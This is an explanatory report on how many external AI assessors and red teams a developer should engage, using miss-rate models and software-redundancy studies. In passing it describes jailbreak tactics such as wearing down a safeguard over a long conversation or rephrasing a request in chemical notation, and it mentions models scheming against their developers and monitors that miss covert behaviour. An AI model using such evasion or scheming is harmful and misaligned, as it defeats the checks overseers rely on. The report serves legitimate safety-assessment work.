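# How many external AI auditors and red teams to engage, and why they miss the same flaws

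## What external AI assessments are and what a second assessor is for

An external AI assessment is an examination of an AI developer's models or safety practices by people who do not work for that developer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own systems before release, for example to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also bring in outside organisations to repeat that testing, extend it or look for flaws in it. This report calls all of these outsiders *assessors*, including evaluators, auditors and red teams. An *engagement* is one agreed piece of work by one assessor, with a scope, a period, and terms of access and publication.

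*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for external assessment. A developer's staff cannot anticipate every way a model might do harm, and the company judging the risk also wants to ship on time. External assessment remains mostly voluntary. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The phrase is singular, but it leaves open how many assessors a developer should have and whether a second would find anything the first did not.

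### What assessors do

Most engagements consist of model testing, in which the assessor gives the model questions or tasks and scores its responses. The tests measure either a capability, such as whether the model can plan a cyberattack, or a propensity, such as whether it deceives its users. METR, a nonprofit, builds sets of tasks that measure how well models carry out AI research on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.

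Red-teaming is an attempt to make an AI system fail. Testers write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They may wear down a safeguard over a long conversation or restate a forbidden request in chemical notation that the filter does not recognise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that results depend heavily on the testers' skill and that even expert teams can overlook new attack methods.

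An assessor who reviews the developer's own work may never use the model. The Forum describes three depths of review. In replication, the assessor re-runs the developer's tests. In a methodology review, the assessor asks whether those tests measure the right thing, since a quiz on pathogens, for instance, may measure general knowledge of microbiology but reveal little about the ability to build a weapon. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the reasoning from test results to the claim that the model is safe to release. Each depth misses some flaws. A methodology review cannot catch a bug that appears only when the test runs, and faithfully re-running a badly chosen test will produce the same misleading number. METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, is an early example of this work.

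An audit of company practice covers more than the model. It includes matters such as who can approve a release, how well the company guards its model files, and whether it monitors the systems its own staff use. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word *audit* for work that checks a company's claims and measures its practices against standards, with deep access to non-public information. In January 2026 they wrote that auditing of frontier AI in this full sense did not yet exist, although they counted METR's sabotage review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They knew of no outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture. METR has since moved closer to that. Six of its employees now work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level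 Access In AI Safety Push*.

### One engagement from scope to report

SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, assessed OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. External assessments typically happen before release, and this one is unusually well documented.

The two sides first agree on the question, the dates and the access, nearly always in a confidential contract written for that assessment. Brundage and colleagues note that regulators and the public rarely see the terms. In this case OpenAI agreed to five business days.

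Then the developer gives the assessor access to the model, usually through the same kind of interface that paying customers use. Practical problems can disrupt testing at this stage. The developer may limit the number of requests per hour, or invalidate earlier results by updating the model partway through. A fault in the interface may appear only after a test has run for hours. SecureBio had four business days instead of five for its assessment, and it reduced the scope.

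Once the assessor has scored the model's answers, the developer can respond. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that the ideal is a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before deciding on release. Four days leave little time to repeat that cycle.

The developer may mention an external assessment in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model, often with little detail on method. Some assessors also publish on their own websites. SecureBio published a disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an assessment, written by an association of assessors called the AI Evaluator Forum. Under that standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and SecureBio had a fifth of that time. Outsiders know this only because SecureBio disclosed it. A system card could have truthfully said that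 outside experts had tested the model for biological risk without mentioning how little time they had.

### Who the assessors are, and how few

At the end of 2026, nonprofits do much of the best-known external assessment work. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio and FAR.AI each have a speciality; FAR.AI, for example, tests how well safeguards withstand attack. Commercial firms include the security company Irregular, the red-teaming firms Gray Swan and Haize Labs, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Large contractors also do this work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for its clients. Governments run their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which have tested models before release. The *NAAIMES Best Practice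 Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) lists the network's ten members, nine countries and the European Union, though a member government may not have a team that can test a frontier model quickly. Academics also assess models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have once assessed each other's.

The field is smaller than the list makes it look. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK institute was far larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom and campaigns for laws on independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The AI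 Evaluator Forum started with eight members in December 2025 and had twelve by the following November.

These staff numbers limit how many assessors developers can realistically be advised to engage. Apollo Research has committed six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If Apollo has not grown since January, that is 30 to 40 per cent of its staff on one client. Three teams of that size at each of six developers would occupy 108 of the field's few hundred people at a time, and a biosecurity specialist cannot easily fill a vacancy on a team that studies deception. The field's growth will ease the shortage, but demand is growing too. California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one on standards for organisations that employ evaluators and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public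 Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

The money comes from philanthropy, the developers themselves and, for the institutes, taxpayers. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies. It has also disclosed that it needs access to unreleased models and uses some company products without paying for all the computing power, and that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which is critical of the field, traces staff, board members and donors that the Forum's members share with one another and with AI companies. It does not show that these ties ever changed a finding. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, explained such ties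 to NPR by saying that people with the necessary expertise will have crossed paths. Both can be right, and a small field with common training and donors is a place to look for common blind spots.

### Misses, false alarms and the second team

An assessor can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a flaw that was present and within scope but that the assessor did not report. A *false alarm* is a reported flaw that does not exist, perhaps because a scoring script misread a harmless answer. Developers have good reason to re-check embarrassing findings, so false alarms tend to be discovered, but a miss stays hidden until an attacker, a user or another assessor finds the flaw. So nobody can work out an assessor's miss rate from its reports, and the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

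A flaw counts as a miss only if it was within the assessment's scope. When SecureBio narrowed its work on Astra, any flaw in the part it dropped could no longer count as a miss, though it would be just as dangerous.

Suppose a developer has a filter meant to stop its model from helping anyone cultivate a dangerous pathogen, and hires two teams. If both teams attack the filter separately, the developer has *redundancy*, meaning that one team can catch what the other overlooked. The benefit depends on how much their misses overlap. Say the filter has 100 flaws and each team misses 30. If the misses are independent, about 9 flaws escape both teams (30 per cent of 30). If the teams think alike and miss exactly the same flaws, 30 escape, and the second team adds only misplaced confidence. The developer must also investigate false alarms from two teams instead of one.

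Suppose instead that one team tests the biology filter while the other tests whether the model can break into computer networks. This is *divided scope*. It widens coverage, but 30 flaws in the biology filter still escape because only one team tested it. The developer can truthfully announce two assessors even though neither area got a second opinion.

Many announcements of "several assessors" describe this second arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets them out, are largely separate:

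- Apollo Research examines whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR looks at alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and at monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
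- Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests, a six-week job according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The assessors' work overlaps somewhat. Apollo and METR could each find a monitor that fails to notice covert behaviour, and Transluce might spot the faulty test that let the behaviour through. But if Goodfire misreads what is happening inside a model during training, nobody else on the list has the job of catching the mistake. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes what looks like a similar arrangement. METR assesses risk across the company, while SecureBio, as Reuters reported, reviews the chapter of the company's risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing, among other areas.

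With so few qualified people, dividing the scope often makes sense, because any flaw in an area that no one examines will be missed. But readers can misinterpret the number of assessors. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter suggesting that developers admit multiple evaluation groups, all with the same access as the company's own safety staff. Equal access makes redundancy possible, but there is none unless at least two of the groups examine the same question.

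### Where the views part

There are four competing views on how a developer should use external assessors. The first is that it should engage several on the same question, because each will catch something the others overlook. The second is that variety matters more than number, so the developer should pick teams with different methods, tools and backgrounds, because similar teams miss the same flaws. The third is that the developer should concentrate the effort in one lead assessor with deep and lengthy access, because repeating a shallow assessment does not make it deeper. The fourth is that none of this helps much while developers choose and pay their own assessors, so someone else should appoint the assessors and handle their payment.

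A developer could combine them to some extent, but time, staff and the need for secrecy limit this, and the choice among them depends on four things. One is how much the findings of separate assessors overlap. Two teams with almost no findings in common have probably missed a lot, which is a reason to engage a third. Nearly identical findings are harder to interpret, because the teams may have found most of the flaws or may share a blind spot.

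The remedy for shared failures depends on their cause. If assessors miss the same flaws because they trained in the same places and use the same tools, it helps to add one with different training and tools. But if they miss them because the developer gave everyone the same incomplete documents, only deeper access will help.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint, the version of a model about to be released, come too late for failures that arise earlier in development. If that is right, five assessors who all arrive in release week would miss the same failures, whatever their methods.

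What assessors may publish also matters. If an assessor finds a flaw but the developer uses its right of redaction to remove the paragraph describing it, outside readers, including the next assessor, know no more about the flaw than if the first assessor had missed it.

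## The case for engaging several assessors

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that companies' in-house safety teams may not be large or diverse enough to represent the public that will use their models, or to match the scale of the risks the companies acknowledge. As evidence, it listed flaws that separate research groups had found in models after release, including weaknesses in languages with little training data, in image generators, and in the services that let customers retrain a model on their own data. The list shows that outsiders find flaws, but it leaves out the groups that looked and found none, so a developer can't use it to estimate what a fifth group would add to the first four.

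Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to do more than hire additional contractors. When they wrote, the leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They proposed a *safe harbour*, under which companies would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they followed agreed disclosure rules, and would stop suspending their accounts. Universities or nonprofits could decide who qualified. They thought invitation-only programmes were a poor substitute, partly because admission seemed to depend on knowing people at the company. That impression came from informal discussions with colleagues, so it is weaker evidence than a survey of applicants would be. Still, a company that invites people it already knows can easily end up with several teams that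 think alike.

More testers help only if their reports reach someone who can fix the flaws. At an October 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described his own disclosure process as ad hoc, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog. A flaw in the interface that other companies use to build on a model affects all of them, and it is unclear whom a researcher should tell. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure, which adapts the reporting rules of software security to AI and includes a process for adjudicating reports. A developer that opens its model to hundreds of strangers needs such a scheme, though one with two contractors can probably manage without it.

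Developers also say they want several assessors. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "protect against blind spots" and that it supports "a diverse group of qualified assessor organizations". For its o3 model, it named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). A year later, when it announced its four embedded assessors, it promised to keep working with "multiple independent third parties", ITPro reported. Anthropic already works with three organisations and is in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face.

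Most of this is support for breadth. The outside assessments of GPT-5 that OpenAI lists cover long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, among other areas, so the assessors again seem to have covered different areas. The Frontier Model Forum even suggests giving adversarial testers a list of known vulnerabilities "to avoid redundant effort". That makes sense when testers are scarce, but the strong form of the argument for several assessors is that they should check for the same flaws, and it rests on a short calculation.

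### How fast the chance of a miss falls

Suppose a flaw is present and each assessor who examines the question misses it with probability *m*. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so that one assessor's failure says nothing about whether the next will fail. Two assessors both miss the flaw with probability *m* × *m*, and in general:

P(all *n* assessors miss the flaw) = *m*^*n*

If the assessors differ in skill, their miss rates multiply in the same way. A strong team that misses 20 per cent of flaws and a weak one that misses 70 per cent together miss 14 per cent, so even a weak second team helps.

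This example assumes that *m* = 0.4, that a flaw nobody finds causes 100 units of harm, in whatever unit the developer uses, and that the developer fixes any flaw an assessor reports.

| Assessors on the same question | Chance that all miss the flaw | Expected loss avoided by the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60 |
| 2 | 16% | 24 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 9.6 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 3.8 |

Each assessor removes 60 per cent of the risk left by those before it, so each removes less than the last. The second is therefore much better value than the fourth, though both do the same work and may charge the same fee.

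All of this depends on the assessors being independent. If they all miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 40 per cent. The formula gives an upper limit on what extra assessors of this quality can achieve when they don't coordinate their methods.

### When to stop adding assessors

A developer should add an assessor as long as the expected loss avoided exceeds the fee. If *L* is the loss from an unfound flaw and *c* is the fee, the *n*th assessor is worth engaging when:

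*L* × *m*^(*n* − 1) × (1 − *m*) > *c*

If each assessor charges a fee of 5, the developer in the example above should engage three, because the third avoids a loss of 9.6 and the fourth would avoid only 3.8.

Nobody knows the value of *m* for an AI assessor, and the number of assessors to engage depends on it in a slightly odd way. The next table keeps the loss at 100 and the fee at 5.

| Miss rate of each assessor | Number worth engaging | Chance that all of them miss the flaw |
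|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 4% |
| 40% | 3 | 6.4% |
| 60% | 5 | 7.8% |
| 80% | 7 | 21% |
| 97% | 0 | no assessor engaged |

It makes sense to engage more assessors when they are mediocre than when they are good, because each one leaves more flaws for the next to find. But if they are bad enough, engaging even one costs more than it saves. A developer that has engaged seven assessors may have been especially careful, or it may have had only weak ones available.

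The recommended number of assessors rises slowly with the size of the loss. With the miss rate back at 40 per cent, the rule recommends six assessors if the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, and eight if it is 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds only two or three assessors, so catastrophic risk alone does not justify engaging dozens on one question. The number also depends on whose loss is counted. If a developer would bear 100 of a loss of 1,000 and the public would bear the rest, a developer that counts only its own share will stop at three assessors when the public would want six. This is part of the argument for letting someone other than the developer appoint the assessors.

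The loss should also reflect the chance that a flaw exists. If a developer thinks its filter has only a one-in-four chance of containing a serious flaw, the loss falls from 100 to 25, and the rule recommends two assessors.

The fee should account for the developer's other expenses, staff time and security risk as well as any payment to the assessor. OpenAI says that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Transluce is taking no payment for its work inside OpenAI, but OpenAI still has to cover the computing costs and provide equipment and desks. Staff must also answer questions, and each new team with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of leaks. Some experiments are too expensive to repeat. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it retrained them to see how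 dangerous an attacker could make them. It then asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the experiment, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure for it. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, but a review of this kind doesn't provide a second run of the experiment to compare with the developer's.

Assessors are scarce, and one who gives a third opinion on one question can't give a first opinion on another. Suppose there are three areas of risk, each with a potential loss of 100, and three assessors who can each assess any area and who each miss 40 per cent of flaws. If they all examine the same area, the expected loss is 6.4 there and 100 in each of the others, or 206.4 in total. With one assessor per area it is 120. The formula therefore favours covering every serious area once before getting a second opinion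 on any of them, unless one area is far more dangerous than the rest. With these numbers, a second opinion on the biology filter reduces the expected loss more than a first look at another area only if the potential loss in biology is more than two and a half times as large. This is the best defence of the divided scopes that developers have chosen so far, but it applies only until every serious area has its first assessor. After that, each additional assessor should provide redundancy.

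No study or standard appears to set a number of assessors for an AI developer. The Frontier Model Forum's guide doesn't set one, and it noted in August 2025 that prescribed standards for outside assessment did not yet exist. OpenAI said much the same about embedded assessments in November 2026, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The tables above can't supply a number either, because they rest on invented miss rates and fees. The rule can still require a developer that stops at one assessor to say whether it believes the assessor rarely misses anything, the possible loss is small, or a second assessor would cost too much.

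### What to do when assessors disagree

More assessors also raise more false alarms. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting a flaw that does not exist, the chance that at least one of three does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. With six assessors it is about 26 per cent. A developer that investigates every report will waste more time as the panel grows, and it may be tempted to act only when most of the panel agrees.

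That would lose nearly all the benefit. The comparison below sets three assessors against one under different rules, assuming that each assessor has a miss rate of 40 per cent and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for acting | Real flaw goes unaddressed | Developer acts on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor, act on the report | 40% | 5% |
| Three assessors, act if any one reports a flaw | 6.4% | 14% |
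| Three assessors, act if at least two do | 35% | 0.7% |
| Three assessors, act only if all three do | 78% | 0.01% |

A developer that pays for three assessors and follows the majority lets through almost as many real flaws as it would with one. If each assessor misses more than half of the flaws, the majority misses even more. For example, if each misses 60 per cent, the majority misses 65 per cent. A jury is more reliable than a single juror only if each juror is right more often than not, and an assessor looking for a well-hidden flaw may well not be.

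Majority rule can still make sense when false alarms are very harmful. If a flaw is as likely to be present as absent, majority rule is better only if a false alarm does more than twice as much harm as a missed flaw. If one system in ten has the flaw, a false alarm needs to do only a quarter as much harm as a missed flaw. A false alarm that delays a major release for weeks could plausibly do that much harm, at least if the flaw is minor.

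But it is usually cheaper for the developer to check each report. If one team reports a prompt that gets past a filter, the developer can run the prompt again. If it works, the flaw exists even though the other two teams missed it, so no vote is needed. Suppose that re-running the tests exposes nine in ten false alarms and never dismisses a real flaw. The developer can then investigate every report and act on a false alarm in only about 1.5 per cent of cases, while the share of real flaws missed stays at 6.4 per cent.

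Developers sometimes fail to reproduce a real flaw. The Frontier Model Forum points out that frontier models do not give the same answer every time, that small changes to a prompt can alter the result, and that replication may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original test. If a flaw appears on average once in 50 attempts, ten attempts to reproduce it will all fail more than 80 per cent of the time, and a developer would need about 150 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again. An assessor who reports a rare failure should therefore say how often it occurred, and a developer that fails to reproduce it in a few attempts has not refuted the report.

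Some disagreements between assessors can't be settled by re-running a test. OpenAI invited a panel of experts to try biological scenarios of their own on a version of its model that would answer any request. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This was a kind of redundancy, because several people were judging the same thing. Averaging their scores is a reasonable way to smooth out generous and harsh markers, but it is a bad way to treat an outlier, because the expert who found the model alarmingly useful may have tried something that nobody else did. The developer should read that expert's reasons before averaging the scores.

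Agreement that a system is safe also deserves some weight. The Frontier Model Forum says that similar conclusions from independent parties using different methods strengthen confidence in a model's safety. At the same rates as before, a developer that initially puts the chance of a flaw at 50 per cent should lower it to about 30 per cent after one clean report, 15 per cent after two and 7 per cent after three. If the three assessors share a blind spot that covers the flaw, the second and third reports should hardly change the developer's estimate.

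### The tests of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are among the few AI safeguards that several outside groups are known to have attacked. They are filters meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports thousands of hours of red-teaming, but hours are a poor substitute for *n* in the formula. A tester who spends another hour on a favourite approach is not making an independent attempt.

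The study also shows how to make a finding checkable. Its rubric lists the topics that a full answer would cover, and the grader counts the model's answer as sufficient only if it covers a set number of them. The grader also considers technical depth and concrete steps. With a written test like this, two teams can agree on whether a jailbreak worked without trusting each other's judgement. They still have to choose the threshold. If it is low, harmless answers will count as breaches, and if it is high, an answer that gives an attacker half of what they need will count as a success for the filter.

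More organisations tested a later version of the system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and FAR.AI for red-teaming it. They also credit HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with freelance security testers, for supporting their own human red-teaming. Having two government bodies and a nonprofit attack the same family of safeguards is closer to real redundancy than most of the testing developers announce.

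The evidence is still weak on what each extra team adds, because the outside groups tested "various versions" of the system. If one team breaks a version that another team never saw, the first team may have been more skilful, or the developer may have introduced the flaw between the two versions. Similarly, a team that finds nothing may have tested the system after the developer fixed the flaws it would have found. The 2025 and 2026 systems also differ, so a change in results between them can't be attributed to the number of testers.

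Developers have a good reason to keep changing a safeguard during testing, since they don't want to leave a known flaw unfixed while other teams finish their work. But they could fix the live system and give the remaining teams a frozen copy to attack, without telling them what earlier teams had found. The later teams would spend some time rediscovering old flaws, but the developer would learn how many of their findings were new.

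## The case for choosing assessors that differ

The formula for several assessors holds only if their misses are independent. Software engineers once made the same assumption about programs. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using paired programs to control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. The method stayed mostly in safety-critical systems because N programs cost about N times as much as one. People are experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The extra programs add a lot of reliability if they fail independently, but for years nobody designed an experiment to test whether they do.

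### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had students at two American universities write 27 programs from a single specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on another million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

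The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults in the programs appeared in more than one of them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct on paper but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot one of the ways they could. Coming from two different universities didn't help, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Experience didn't help either, as the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others.

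A developer that engages teams in different countries and forbids them to talk to each other takes roughly the same precautions as Knight and Leveson did. Their result suggests that these precautions aren't enough to stop the teams from missing the same flaws.

They offered two explanations for the common faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and the students did name similar parts as the most difficult. Alternatively, programmers may make all sorts of mistakes, but ordinary testing removes the unusual ones and leaves the common ones. Either explanation could apply to AI assessors. Developers test their own models first, so the flaws left for outsiders may be mostly hard to find.

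The experiment used only one problem, its programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. The original paper claimed only that extra versions might add less reliability than the independence formula predicts, not that they were useless.

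### Why separate teams miss the same flaws

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs can fail on the same inputs even if the programmers never met. The argument applies equally well to assessors who miss the same flaws.

Let θ be the difficulty of a flaw, meaning the chance that an assessor picked at random from some population misses it. Two assessors picked separately from that population both miss the flaw with probability θ². Averaging over all the flaws gives:

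P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The second step uses the definition of variance. The squared mean is the result if the assessors were independent, and the variance is what the developer loses because some flaws are harder to find than others. A variance can't be negative, so two assessors from the same population never do better on average than independent ones. They do equally well only if every flaw is equally hard to find. Otherwise, a miss by the first assessor suggests that the flaw is hard to find, so the second is more likely to miss it too.

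Even small differences in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of programs a system needs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on average on 2 in 10,000 inputs, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. If the programs failed independently, a system of five would have a failure rate below one in a billion, but with these differences in difficulty it takes seventeen.

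The figure of seventeen doesn't apply to a developer that investigates every assessor's report, because Eckhardt and Lee assumed a majority vote among software versions.

### A worked example

Suppose that each assessor finds half of the flaws easy, missing each of them 10 per cent of the time, and the other half hard, missing each of them 70 per cent of the time. The average miss rate of 40 per cent, the loss of 100 and the fee of 5 are the same as in the earlier example. The table compares independent assessors with similar ones, who all find the same flaws hard.

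| Assessors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if similar | Loss avoided by the last one, if independent | Loss avoided by the last one, if similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 24 | 15 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 17.2% | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 12.0% | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 8.4% | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The second similar assessor is worth much less than the formula for independent ones predicts, but the fourth is worth more. Similar assessors leave more flaws for later ones to find, so the developer should engage four instead of three. It will still be worse off, with 12 per cent of flaws escaping instead of 6.4 per cent. But similarity doesn't always increase the number worth engaging. If the fee were 20, the developer should engage two assessors if they are independent but only one if they are similar, because a second similar one would avoid a loss of just 15.

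### What a different method adds

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each flaw, so for methods A and B the formula becomes:

P(A and B both miss) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same flaws tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the flaws that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. So different assessors can in theory do better than independent ones, but similar assessors never can.

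In the worked example, suppose a second kind of assessor has the opposite strengths. It misses 70 per cent of the flaws that the first kind finds easy and 10 per cent of those that the first kind finds hard. Each kind misses 40 per cent of flaws overall. But every flaw is easy for one of them, so the chance that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7 per cent. Two different assessors therefore miss fewer flaws than five similar ones, who together miss 8.4 per cent.

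The developer can also stop hiring sooner. A third assessor of either kind would reduce the chance of a miss from 7 to 2.8 per cent, but this would lower the expected loss by only 4.2, which is less than the fee. The fees and remaining expected loss total 17 with two opposite assessors, compared with 32 with four similar ones.

The different assessor can be the more useful second choice even if it is worse overall. Suppose it misses 80 per cent of the flaws that the first assessor finds easy and 30 per cent of the hard ones, or 55 per cent overall. Together the two miss 14.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for two copies of the better assessor. Seven out of eight flaws that the first assessor misses are hard ones, so the second assessor's value depends mostly on how many of those it finds. A developer that picks the two assessors with the best overall records may therefore pick the wrong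 second one.

Negative covariance isn't valuable in itself, though. Suppose two assessors each look for a different half of the flaws and miss 40 per cent of that half. Their covariance is as negative as that of the pair with opposite strengths, but 40 per cent of all flaws escape because only one assessor looks for each flaw.

### An experiment with people looking for faults

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied both models to people searching for faults in a single program. That task is much closer to what AI assessors do than writing a program is. The data came from an earlier experiment in which students examined two simulated railway signalling programs. Each contained eight planted faults, based on real ones that researchers had found in the work of signalling contractors. The final data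 covered 27 students trained to check the code by reading it and 36 trained to test the program by running it.

From the share of each group that missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults a pair would miss.

| Pair | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

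The mixed pair was the best in both programs, although testers were slightly worse than checkers on average. In the second program, it also did better than it would have if testers and checkers missed faults independently. There, 94 per cent of testers but only 15 per cent of checkers missed one fault, while 81 per cent of checkers and 28 per cent of testers missed another. In the first program, the covariance between the two groups' miss rates was slightly positive, so mixing the methods helped less.

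The advantage grows with the size of the team. At the same miss rates for the second program, four checkers would miss about 12 per cent of the faults, while two checkers and two testers would miss 4 per cent. For the first program, the figures are about 11 and 6 per cent.

These results come from sixteen planted faults and students who had only just learned the job, and the results for pairs were calculated from data on people working alone. Manual red-teaming and automated testing of an AI model may not differ by the same amount. But the experiment shows that people can miss different flaws because they use different methods, and that negative covariance can occur in practice. Littlewood and colleagues thought negative covariance was unlikely for separately written programs but more plausible for fault-finding methods.

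They also proved that a developer who would be equally happy with two assessors using method A or two using method B should prefer one of each. The same applies to larger numbers under similar conditions. For example, five engagements across three methods are better divided two, two and one than three, one and one. The condition matters because if one method is much stronger than the other, using it twice can be better than using each once, even if the covariance is negative.

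To apply the rule, a developer needs to know something about what each assessor is good at, though it may be enough to know this by type of flaw. In the railway data, checkers missed 70 per cent of the faults that involved the labels for train routes, but only 33 per cent of the others. For testers the figures were 29 and 55 per cent. From these averages alone, Littlewood and colleagues predicted that a mixed pair would miss 18.8 per cent of faults across the two programs, close to the 18.9 per cent they calculated from the individual faults. Their prediction for two checkers was less accurate, at 20.7 per cent instead of 24.4, because the averages hide differences in difficulty within each type.

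Flaws also differ in how much harm they do, so an assessor who finds one serious flaw may reduce the risk more than one who finds dozens of trivial flaws. Littlewood and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with each fault weighted by how often it would make the program fail, and found similar rules. An AI developer would want to weight each flaw by the harm it could cause.

### When one shared factor makes everyone fail

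Assessors can also miss a flaw that is easy to find. If a developer gives them all the same logs and the relevant entries are missing, none of them will notice it. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure and have long used the *beta-factor model* to describe it in backup equipment. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the model to audits of AI agents, including audits by other AI agents.

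In their version, the auditor may share components with the system it is auditing, such as the underlying model, the software tools or the safety filters. Each shared component *i* has some probability γᵢ of making both of them miss a fault. If the components act independently, the probability that at least one of them does so is:

γ = 1 − ∏(1 − γᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the shared components are multiplied together. If no common cause occurs, each reviewer misses the fault independently with probability *q*. The overall miss rate *m*, the beta factor β and the chance that *n* reviewers with the same shared components all miss the fault are then:

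*m* = γ + (1 − γ) × *q*

β = γ / *m*

P(all *n* miss) = γ + (1 − γ) × *q*^*n*

The beta factor is the share of a reviewer's misses that come from a common cause. As *n* grows, *q*^*n* shrinks towards zero but γ stays the same, so adding similar reviewers cannot reduce the chance of a miss below γ.

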